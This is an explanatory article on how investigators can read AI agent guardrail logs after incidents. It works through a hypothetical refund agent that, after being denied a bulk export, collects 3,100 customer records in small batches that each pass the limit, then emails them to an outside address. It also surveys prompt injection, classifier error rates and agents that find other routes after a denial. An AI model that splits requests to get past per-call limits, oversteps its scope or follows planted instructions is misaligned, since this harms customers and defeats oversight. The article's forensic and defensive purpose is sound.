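# What runtime guardrail logs can and cannot establish in AI incident investigations

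## Guardrails, agents and the records they produce

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, with access to tools. It can query a database, issue a refund, run a program or send an email, and it works through a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A guardrail is a component outside the model that checks an input, an output or a proposed action while the agent is running, then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. Guardrails usually log each decision, and after an incident the log can look like a ready-made account of which agent requested which action and when, which rule applied, and what the guardrail decided.

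A guardrail log records the guardrail's decisions, but investigators usually need to know what the agent did, what harm followed and who is accountable for it. How much the log helps depends on what its entries contain and which other records exist.

### From a model's output to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls the code that assembles the model's input, reads its output and passes requests to tools "scaffolding". When the output contains a tool call (the name of a tool and its arguments), the scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result to the model as input for its next step. This loop can run for a handful of calls or for thousands of steps, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

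Much of the text that enters the loop comes from outside, and some of it may contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues describe how an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Agents also do damage without an attacker. One agent with remote access to its user's computer changed the system until the computer was unusable. So operators add a check that runs before a tool call is executed.

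In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs a refund agent on a model that another company developed. The developer is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The agent has a customer-database tool, a refund tool and an email tool. A guardrail covers the first two but not the email tool. The agent requests a bulk export of customer data, and the guardrail denies it. The agent then makes 31 lookups of 100 customer records each, and the guardrail allows every one. The 3,100 records then reach an address outside the company by email. The guardrail's log holds 32 entries for the episode, one denial and 31 permissions, and nothing about the email.

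*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes how Oathpost, a guardrail system for agents, handles a tool call. Code wrapped around the tool intercepts the call and sends a description of it to a separate service, the decision point. That service looks up recent activity, such as how many calls the agent has made, and evaluates the operator's policy. It also checks whether anyone has switched the agent off or given a required approval. It writes its decision to a database before returning one of three answers: allow, deny, or require a person's approval. The wrapper then runs the tool or blocks the call. Other designs write the entry after answering, or let the action go ahead when logging fails, so entries can go missing.

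A refusal also becomes part of the agent's input. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes a script that inspects a command to delete files and blocks it. The model then receives the reason. The refund agent's next input would likewise include the fact that requests for more than 100 records fail.

Some checks are fixed rules, such as a cap on the number of records. Others are classifiers, models that score text for a risk; the guardrails in Microsoft's Foundry platform flag content when its score passes a severity threshold. Both kinds sometimes miss actions they should stop or block acceptable ones. A more basic limit is that many checks judge one call at a time. When Microsoft introduced a specification for agent guardrails in June 2026, it gave the example of a credential for the chat service Slack that is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous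 once the agent has read a confidential document. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a policy that takes earlier actions into account, so it can deny a network transmission after access to sensitive data even where each step would be acceptable alone. The retailer's cap of 100 records applies to each lookup separately, so all 31 lookups pass.

### Where guardrails sit

The position of a guardrail limits what it can check and therefore what can appear in its log.

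A guardrail at the model's input or output examines text, either the user's request before the model processes it or the final answer before it reaches the user. It may not examine any of the actions in between. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output.

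A guardrail at the tool gateway examines the call itself. The check can sit in a wrapper inside the agent's own program, in a hook that a coding agent runs before each call, or in a gateway in front of a tool server. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) compared these positions in Oathpost. The wrapper receives every argument but no network destination. The gateway receives the tool's name and arguments but takes the caller's identity from its own configuration, so its log entries name the agent the administrator said would connect. OpenAI notes that tool guardrails run only on the tools to which developers attach them, which is the retailer's problem with email.

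The network boundary comes later, where traffic leaves the agent's environment. A proxy there works even for agents whose code the operator does not control. In Oathpost, the proxy receives a web request's destination and the top-level fields of its structured data, but not the definition of the tool that produced them.

In OpenAI's design, human approval pauses the run before the tool executes. A person or the surrounding application approves or rejects the pending call, and the run resumes from its saved state. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, instead blocks a network request that needs approval and writes a record. If the user approves, Docker writes a second record with the same approval number. The approval covers later requests but does not retry the blocked one, so the two records do not prove that the original request eventually went through.

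### A decision record, field by field

A decision record is the entry a guardrail writes when it allows, denies or escalates an action. Bradley B (2026) argues for recording decisions in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, a proposal to the internet standards body IETF, because a log of actions omits refusals, since a denied action never happens. The table shows the record for the denied export beside the nearest fields in Docker's published format for its own audit records.

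| Field | The denied export (invented) | Counterpart in Docker's format |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | Time at which Docker recorded the event |
| Agent | refund-agent-2 | Agent, when known; identifier of its sandbox |
| Acting for | Support-desk account, ticket 48113 | Username and email address of the signed-in user |
| Requested action | Export from customer database | Action type; target, such as a file path, tool or host |
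| Parameters | All customers, all fields, one file | No values; names of parameters at most |
| Rule or classifier | Maximum 100 records per request | Name of the matching rule |
| Version | Policy version 7 | Policy identifier, without a separate version field |
| Result | Deny | Decision |
| Reason | Request exceeds record limit | Reason and code, on denials only |

Several of these fields provide limited evidence. The support-desk account is shared, so the record identifies a department and a ticket but not a person. The parameters distinguish a request for one customer from a request for all of them, but they are also the field that systems most often omit, for privacy and storage reasons. According to *Monitoring*, Anthropic's documentation for its Cowork agent, the exported log includes tool arguments only if an administrator turns them on, and the software cuts individual strings at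 512 characters. If the retailer raised its cap from 50 to 100 the week before, an entry without a policy version cannot show which limit the guardrail applied. The events in Oathpost include the policy version and the result of every rule, not just the one that failed.

The reason field is the easiest to read too much into. It contains the guardrail's ground for refusing but doesn't explain why the agent wanted the data. Under a format like Docker's, the 31 permissions would have no reason field.

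The logged result can mislead if the record does not also include the enforcement mode. Docker's sample record has the decision "deny" and the mode "audit", which its documentation defines as recording the decision without enforcing policy. The word "deny" alone therefore does not show whether the connection went through.

### The transcript, the execution record and the network log

The transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results. It may include the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working towards its next action. For the refund agent, it would hold the support ticket, including any planted instruction, as well as the refusal, the 31 lookups and the text of the email. It is the only one of these records that covers the whole task from the agent's side. It can be hard to assemble because the instructions come from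 several places, and Kirgis and colleagues found that reconstructing an agent's exact input can be difficult even in test settings. The transcript also shows only what each tool returned to the agent, so if the email tool returned "sent", the transcript contains "sent" whether or not the mail server sent the email.

A tool or target system writes an execution record when an action takes effect there. The database's log would show 31 queries and the number of rows each returned. The mail server's log would show the recipient, the time and the size of the message. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another IETF proposal, proposes that services record each request as it arrives at their own boundary, not as the agent reports it, so that an auditor need not trust the agent. Product logs can blur the distinction between execution records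 and agent-side records. Cowork exports one event when a tool call is permitted and another when the tool finishes, with a field for success or failure. The second event is better evidence of execution than the first, but it still comes from the agent's side, and the target system's log may differ from it.

The network log, from a firewall or proxy, records when each connection was made, from which machine, to which host and often how much data it carried. It needs no cooperation from the agent or its tools, but it shows little about what was sent or why. Docker's network records give a host and port. Where the policy checks individual web requests, they also give the method and path, but not the query string. For the refund agent, the log would probably show one more encrypted connection to a mail service that the agent uses all day. The outside address would be inside the encrypted traffic.

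Investigators therefore need to join the records, which is much easier if the systems share an identifier. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, which documents the logs of an agent that handles IT incidents, describes a trace number shared by every event in one request and a call number that pairs the start of a tool call with its end. If the retailer's database and mail server don't store such an identifier, investigators have to match records by time, account and content.

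### The chain of claims

An investigator may want to prove six claims about the refund agent. The claims build on one another, and each requires evidence beyond what the previous one requires.

1. An entry exists. The investigator has the log and finds 32 entries in it. To rely on them, they need grounds for believing in the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the guardrail wrote them. Its completeness, the extent to which every relevant event has an entry, is a separate matter, and the missing email shows why.

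2. The agent made the request. An entry could be a duplicate, a test or a forgery. In Shaw's experiments, which deliberately broke parts of the system, 65 calls left two records each: the agent's software had given up waiting and logged a gap, while the slow decision point went on to log its decision. Counting entries would have overstated the number of calls. The transcript, or a log on the agent's side with the same request number, can settle it.

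3. The action took effect. The 31 permissions show that the lookups could go ahead. In the same experiments 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived after the two-second deadline at which the agent's software would already have stopped waiting, and Shaw concludes that an auditor cannot read "recorded" as "ran". Here the database's log is the evidence. For the email, which has no decision record, the mail server's log has to carry the claim alone.

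4. The agent had authority for it. "Allow" means that a request satisfied the rules as someone had configured them. Whether the retailer had ever authorised its refund agent to collect 3,100 customer records is a question about the ticket, the agent's assigned task and the permissions in force that afternoon. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorisation as something that changes during a run, through approvals, restrictions and expiry, and propose a separate record for each change. As for the email, no guardrail either permitted or refused it, and silence is not a grant of authority.

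5. The action caused the harm. Suppose criminals later use the customers' details. The investigator must show that the data in the email came from the lookups, and that the criminals got it from the email and not from some other leak. Matching contents help with the first part only so far. B separates correspondence, where two records agree about what happened, from precedence, where something establishes which event came first, and a match gives only correspondence.

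6. Someone is answerable for it. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled, after three agents from three organisations have handled the booking. Even a full account of who passed what to whom leaves open what each of them owed the user. For the refund agent the candidates include the retailer that left the email tool uncovered, the companies that supplied the model and the guardrail, and whoever planted an instruction in the ticket, if anyone did. The evidence for choosing among them is mostly outside the logs, in contracts, configuration histories and the duties that the law places on each.

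## Reading an allowed or denied action

Investigators can misread each of the three results that a decision record may hold: allowed, denied, and approved by a person.

### Allowed

An "allow" entry shows that a request passed a check, but the check may have been minimal. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most of the permission prompts a user would otherwise answer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, tools on a fixed safe list, actions covered by the user's own rules and edits to files inside the project all go ahead without reaching the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that 36.8% of the actions that changed something were project edits of this kind. The log doesn't separate these routes well. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, decisions made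 without a prompt have the source "config", whether they came from company policy, a user's rule, the current mode or an earlier approval, and the entry doesn't show which.

A check can also allow an action that the user didn't authorise. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on operations tasks with a known set of permitted targets. The products' checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions outside that set. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, the agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved the deletion. The benchmark permitted only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any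 tool output. When the researchers stated the permitted scope explicitly, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions. So when an investigator finds an allowed action that nobody wanted, an early question is whether anyone had written down the limit it broke.

Sometimes the checker rates an action low on authorisation and allows it anyway. Codex's checker rates authorisation and risk separately. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them, nearly always with a rationale that mentioned small scale or reversibility. A log that kept only the final result would omit the low authorisation ratings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

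An action that the user plainly requested can still do damage. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that auto mode allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. In both cases the log would record an authorised command and the decision to allow it, but the damage would be visible only in the files and the database.

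An allowed action may also fail to run, or run in a different form. Microsoft's incident-handling agent can report that a named person granted temporary permissions "but the action failed to run", because that person's access was too limited. In Claude Code, the approval step can rewrite a call's input, so the command in the decision record may differ from the command in the result.

### Denied

If the guardrail was enforcing its decisions, a denial shows that it stopped one request, but not why the agent made it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted while trying to help, it misjudges what the action will affect, it follows instructions that someone planted, or it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing the last of these in practice at the time. The classifier should block the action in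 all four cases, so the log entries can look alike, and investigators need other records to determine motive.

Some actions are denied even though the checker never judged them dangerous. The products that Yang and colleagues tested block an action if the checker returns no verdict. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's usual checker with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached its second stage, and each refusal counted as a block. Wrongful blocks on a set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. An investigator who saw only the denials might have concluded that the agent had started to misbehave.

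A denial also doesn't show that the agent failed to achieve its goal. After being refused a bulk export, the refund agent collected the records 100 at a time. Vendors expect agents to continue after a denial. Auto mode, for example, adds an instruction to find a safer path and returns control to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Most ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where no reviewer checked them. A second model reviewed the 720 that needed to leave the sandbox and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask in the other three.

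When a log shows a denied action followed by a different, allowed one, the agent may have switched to a safer approach or found another way to do what was denied. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the limits on one tool did not cover another tool that could reach the same files. To tell which happened, the investigator has to compare what the allowed action achieved with what the denied one would have achieved.

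A user can also override a denial. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes an override that permits one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer examines and may deny again. Codex keeps at most ten recent denials per conversation for this purpose, so the list can't replace a full log.

### Approved by a person

Evidence on how people answer approval prompts gives reason to doubt that a person who approved a request considered it first, even though human approval looks like the strongest of the three results.

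Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the rate at 97% by August 2026. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands.

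Anthropic also commissioned a direct test of attention, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so engineers guarding a live system may well do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the case for replacing prompts with its classifier. Still, the decline fits *Let the Agent Do It?*, which found that people's monitoring varies with trust, time and fatigue.

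People outside the software industry also approve many requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven. Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-task actions referred to them for a decision. In this group, 148 out-of-task actions went ahead, 133 of them after human approval.

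Some of those approvals were probably sensible. Most participants agreed to a phone call to confirm a flight, and a user can authorise something that the original task left out. An approval is evidence of consent if the person had the authority to give it, but what they consented to depends on what the prompt displayed. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine build command that also reads the user's credentials because of a malicious software component. The prompt shows only the build command, so a careful user could approve it without knowing that it would read their credentials.

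The number of human approvals in a log may not match the number of decisions people made. In Claude Code's interactive mode, a user may approve file edits for the rest of a session. The first edit then has the source "user_temporary" and later ones have "config". In automated sessions, the later calls keep the original label, so one choice can leave many entries that look like separate human decisions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged a technical failure in the approval prompt as "user_reject", even though the user may never have received the request. Some users also stop answering prompts by turning on full automatic approval. Resilient Cyber, citing Anthropic's usage research, reports that new users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

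### Replaying a rule, re-running a classifier

An investigator who doubts a decision can replay it if someone kept the rule version and the inputs, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input. Replaying the denied export requires policy version 7 and the number of records requested. If the replay also gives "deny", the entry is consistent with the rule. If it gives "allow", a different rule was in force, the software had a fault, or somebody changed the entry. A matching result does not show whether the limit of 100 records was sensible.

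The inputs to a decision can include more than the request, such as counts of recent activity at that moment and the operating mode. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code and restores them when the user switches mode, without changing the settings file. An investigator who replayed commands against the saved file alone would get "allow" for some that went to the classifier. Claude Code exports an event for most mode changes. Anthropic's guide to hooks also shows how to log changes to settings files, but the sample log holds only the time, source and file path, so the investigator still needs a copy of the old file.

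A single Claude Code session can contain decisions made by fixed rules and decisions made by a classifier. The fixed deny and ask rules apply first, according to Anthropic's configuration reference. The classifier's decisions are harder to repeat, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Yang and colleagues obtained three sets of decisions from Claude Code's checker on the same 24 out-of-scope actions and counted 13, 10 and 16 wrong approvals. Yan ran a classifier ten times on each of 20 tools, and its labels for what a tool does varied for five of the ten difficult tools and none of the ten clear ones. Investigators can therefore re-run the classifier many times on a borderline action to estimate how often it would allow the action, but this can't establish why it did so during the incident.

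The investigator also needs the classifier's exact input, which is narrower than the full transcript. Claude Code's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the tools' results. Anthropic removed these so that the agent's arguments and any instructions planted in tool results could not sway the decision. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's reviewer receives a compact transcript that includes tool outputs but no hidden reasoning. A decision that looks absurd to someone reading the full transcript may have been reasonable given the classifier's input.

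### Measured error rates

A classifier's miss rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions it allows, and its false-denial rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks. Results published in 2026 vary widely.

| Checker and test material | Miss rate | False-denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real actions at Anthropic (Anthropic) | 17% of 52 overeager actions | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
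| Claude Code, dangerous commands from the tester study (Anthropic) | 11% | Not reported |
| Codex, synthetic overeager cases and real requests at OpenAI (Trębacz and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Claude Code, ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% overall; 70.3% where the classifier decided | 31.9% where the classifier decided |
| Claude Code, ambiguous tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
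| Codex, ambiguous tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code, ambiguous tasks (Yang and colleagues) | 80% | 31% |

Most of the spread comes from the test material. Ji and Yang used the same benchmark, which deliberately leaves the permitted scope unclear, so their figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic but a better one to the vague requests that tend to precede disputes about authority. On the benchmark's tasks, a denial was very weak evidence that an action was out of scope. In Yang's tests, Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

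The rates also depend on tuning. Auto mode's fast first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. Adding a slower second stage cut false denials to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The rates also change between versions. After the safety company Apollo Research supplied successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attack sets fell from 12% to 7%. An investigator needs the rate for the version in use, measured on work like the deployer's, and that figure may not exist.

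### What a denial is worth as a warning

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the classifier denies 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the rest. It then denies 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its denials are of harmful actions.

- Harmful actions denied: 95% of 100 = 95
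- Acceptable actions denied: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- All denials: 95 + 9,999 = 10,094, of which 0.9% were harmful
- Harmful actions logged as allowed: 100 − 95 = 5

On real actions, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% and a false denial rate of 0.4%. At those rates, the same million actions would produce about 4,083 denials, of which 83, or 2%, would be of harmful actions. Another 17 harmful actions would be allowed. The result depends heavily on how common harmful actions are, which few companies will know. If one action in 100 were harmful instead of one in 10,000, about 49% of the original classifier's denials would be correct.

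Denials are also common. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many denials stopped dangerous actions and how many were false alarms.

Denials are still a security team's most useful warning for deciding what to review first. In the example, a denied action is 94 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, and reviewing the denials, about 1% of the log, finds 95 of the 100 harmful attempts. Some denied actions are alarming in themselves. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Repeated denials can also be stronger evidence of harm. If the classifier's errors were independent, a second denial would raise the chance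 of harm from 0.9% to about 47%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when the agent retries the same command, because whatever misled the classifier the first time is still there.

In an actual incident, if the guardrail enforced its denials, the 95 harmful actions it denied did no damage. The damage came from the five it allowed, or from actions it never checked, and the entries for those five are mixed in with 989,901 harmless permissions. Only about one permission in 198,000 is harmful, but that rate doesn't clear a particular action, because the investigator didn't pick it at random; they are looking at it because something went wrong. A denial is most useful to them as a place to start reading, especially for what the agent did next.

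### Harm without a wrong permission

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* offers a useful measure for harm that builds up from individually acceptable actions. The "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. Under the retailer's per-lookup cap, the refund agent could have copied the whole customer database without the guardrail making a single wrong decision. Investigators have to add up what the permitted actions obtained, then find out whether any check was applied to the total.

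Delegation makes an allowed or denied action harder to interpret. When one agent hands part of a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, and Anthropic notes that the task then looks fully authorised. Auto mode runs a check at the handoff for this reason. An investigator with only the second agent's log could mistake the first agent's choice for the user's request. Microsoft's logs include a parent identifier for each step, which helps investigators trace the instruction back to its source.

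Prompt injection leaves correct-looking entries for another reason. The attacker acts through an agent whose identity and credentials are valid, and the call may resemble ones the agent makes every day. If somebody had planted an instruction in the refund agent's support ticket, the 31 permissions would look the same. Claude Code's classifier never receives tool results, so its input would also lack any text planted in a web page or file. The transcript is more likely to contain the evidence, along with any warning from the separate scan that auto mode runs on incoming content.

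Investigators can also blame injection too readily. Yang and colleagues gave each agent 244 cases with injected instructions, yet every out-of-scope action in their tests came from an ordinary request. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 21 involved prompt injection and 130 involved a model taking a wrong action, with some overlap. But good test results can't rule out an attack. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attacks in 720 attempts against Claude models in auto mode. Weeks later, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported attacks that worked in 60% to 80% of runs, though the samples were very small.

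### Fields that would support stronger inferences

| Inference | Fields that would strengthen it |
|---|---|
| A check examined this action | The rule, setting or classifier that decided; whether enforcement was on |
| The user had authorised it | The request and any stated scope; the target's owner and environment; separate ratings for authorisation and risk |
| It ran in the form checked | A call identifier shared with the execution record; parameters before and after rewriting |
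| The denial was about danger | Score and threshold, or written rationale; a separate code for timeouts and refusals |
| The agent did not reach the same end another way | Later calls with targets and amounts; overrides; links between agents |
| The person understood the request | Who answered; the exact text on screen; times of display and answer; how long the approval lasted |
| The decision can be repeated | Rule text and version; operating mode; classifier model, instructions and exact input |
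| Planted instructions played a part | The origin of each piece of text in the agent's input; warnings from content scans |

Some of these fields are already available. Claude Code, for example, records the same call identifier for a decision and its result. Other fields provide only partial evidence. A response time of one second suggests that nobody read a long command, but even thirty seconds doesn't prove that anybody understood it.

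The classifier's written rationale is probably the most neglected part of the log entry. It may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision, but it can help investigators distinguish errors that look identical in the result field. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Without the rationale, such a miss looks the same as a failure to notice the danger. In one run, Codex still approved 17 out-of-scope actions after Yang and colleagues had stated the scope. They could not determine the cause for 10 of them because nobody had saved the full rationale.

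## Collecting the records and finding what is missing

Investigators cannot recover a rationale that was never saved, but many other records exist for a few weeks before they are routinely deleted. Investigators therefore start by stopping routine deletion. They then list every component of the agent and who holds its records, copy those records and document their custody, and check how much of the agent's activity the copies cover.

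### Stopping deletion

Suppose the retailer learns of the leaked customer data on 1 December, 28 days after the refund agent's lookups. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Unless a legal minimum required longer storage, a retailer that chose the shortest period in each range would have deleted the debug logs of those lookups on 10 November and would delete the operational logs on 3 December. The model provider may delete its copy just as soon. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, so records of an episode that nobody had flagged would be kept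 for 30 days.

The request to stop deletion has to reach every company that holds records, and it should name the agent, the accounts and the dates. The dates need to start before the first known event, because earlier events may have gone unnoticed.

Repairs can destroy evidence too. Investigators can still copy a machine's disk after it is disconnected from the network, but not after it is rebuilt from a clean image. The retailer should save the email tool's current configuration before adding a guardrail, because that configuration is the evidence that the tool had none.

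### Listing the components and their records

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups: system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent received; and cognitive errors, meaning visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. They then ask which records would test each possible cause. They start with the inputs and outputs of every component, not just of the agent as a whole, because a filter or parsing code may have changed the text on its way to or from the model. The list below applies their approach to the refund agent and adds the outside recipient.

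| Component | Likely holder | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider | Exact version; inputs, outputs and reasoning traces; settings that affect how much its answers vary |
| Scaffolding | Retailer, or the company that supplied the agent | Original prompts; text passed to and from the model; log of code changes |
| Guardrail | Retailer or guardrail vendor | Decision records; rules and settings in force; starts, stops and errors |
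| Database, refund and email tools | Retailer or tool vendors | Requests, results and errors; tool version; state before and after |
| Support-desk account | Staff who use it | Permissions they gave the agent; accounts they connected; software settings |
| Outside email address | Its owner or mail host | The message as it arrived; any forwarding |

A provider can find its records more easily if the request includes an identifier. For example, users who report a problem to OpenAI can attach a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the matching logs.

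System documentation can explain things that a transcript can't. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep a change log for each model version, covering training data, feedback, training methods and scaffolding. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This followed a change to its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. Transcripts would show the strange answers, but the prompt's edit history would show who changed the prompt and when those answers became likely. At the retailer, a change log might show that someone installed the email tool after the guardrail was running, which would explain why no check covered the tool.

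Investigators also need to know what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and what state it was in before, during and after the episode. If a request limit stops a support agent from reading a customer's order history, the agent may give generic advice that looks careless, but the tool's error record shows the cause. Some facts are not in any activity log. For example, a web-browsing agent's stored screenshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Public documentation also changes, so Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to archived copies from the time of the incident.

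Few investigators will obtain the whole list. When Ezell and colleagues proposed the framework, it depended on voluntary cooperation, and its one case study, of the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had to rely on public information. From this they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the malicious instructions in an email or had recognised them and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

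### Copying with proof of custody

For each copy, investigators should record who made it, when, from which system and what search they used, because a filter on the agent's name may leave out entries under another name. They should prefer exports in the original format to screenshots, keep one copy untouched and work on a duplicate. When a vendor selects the records, investigators need a written account of how it chose them and what it left out.

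Investigators should also compute a hash of each file, a short code derived from its contents. If anyone later changes the file, recomputing the hash will give a different code. This reveals only changes made after the file was copied, so it can't show that the log was complete or unaltered before then.

### How records go missing

An action can bypass the guardrail, as the refund agent's email did. The guardrail may also be off, whether for a test, during an upgrade or because someone found it annoying. The gap this leaves in the log looks the same as one left by an idle agent, unless a separate record shows when the guardrail stopped and started.

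Some operators keep only a sample of their records to save money. If the retailer kept a random 10% of its agent's runs, there would be a 90% chance that the log contained nothing from the episode. If it kept a random 10% of individual entries instead, about three of the 32 would remain, probably not including the denial. AWS warns against logging only errors and exceptions. If the retailer did that and counted denials as exceptions, its log would contain the refused export but none of the 31 permitted lookups that followed, and an investigator could easily conclude that the guardrail had prevented the leak.

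Entries can also go missing when a logging service crashes or receives more than it can store. Investigators can detect the loss from a gap in the numbering if the guardrail numbers its entries before sending them, but not if the logging service numbers them on arrival, because lost entries then leave no gap.

Short retention periods remove entries that once existed. Under a zero-retention contract, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer to approved customers, the provider doesn't store inputs and outputs by default. If the retailer had such a contract and had not saved the transcript itself, there might be no transcript to collect.

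Redaction at write time removes part of an entry before storage. AWS recommends redacting personal data at this point and calls it the only reliable place to do so. Redaction limits the damage if the log leaks, but an investigator can't undo it. The 31 entries might then show that the agent read 100 customer records each time, but not whose they were. Some products leave out content by design. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft's main audit log holds only metadata about Copilot use, so investigators who need the prompts and responses as legal evidence must collect them through a separate tool.

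Clocks that disagree can make events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the guardrail records the last lookup at 14:09:40 and the mail server records the email at 14:08:50. The email seems to have left before the agent had read the last hundred records. But if the mail server's clock was 90 seconds slow, the email left at 14:10:20. Investigators can measure the difference between the clocks from an event that both systems recorded, preferably one from the same day as the email, because clocks drift.

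Links between agents can be missing even when every log entry survives. If the refund agent had passed the email to a second agent, the second agent's entries might carry only its own name and a new run number. A search for refund-agent-2 would then miss them.

Coverage also depends on dates. Microsoft (2025) began logging administrators' management of Copilot agents between late October and mid-November 2025, so an empty search for September is little evidence that administrators did nothing that month. Someone other than the investigators may also have chosen the dates an investigation covers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry that covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope.

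### The Copilot audit-log gap

When Microsoft 365 Copilot finds and summarises a document for a user, the audit log normally shows that Copilot accessed the file on that person's behalf. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that the log had no record of the access when he asked for a summary without a link to the source file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* reports that the access went unrecorded for any file requested this way, including files the user had never opened through Copilot.

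Accounts differ slightly on what remained in the log. Pistachio calls the log empty, heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an event without the file's name. If an entry remained without the file's name, a check that only counted entries would have found the correct number, but an investigator who searched for a leaked document by name would have found nothing.

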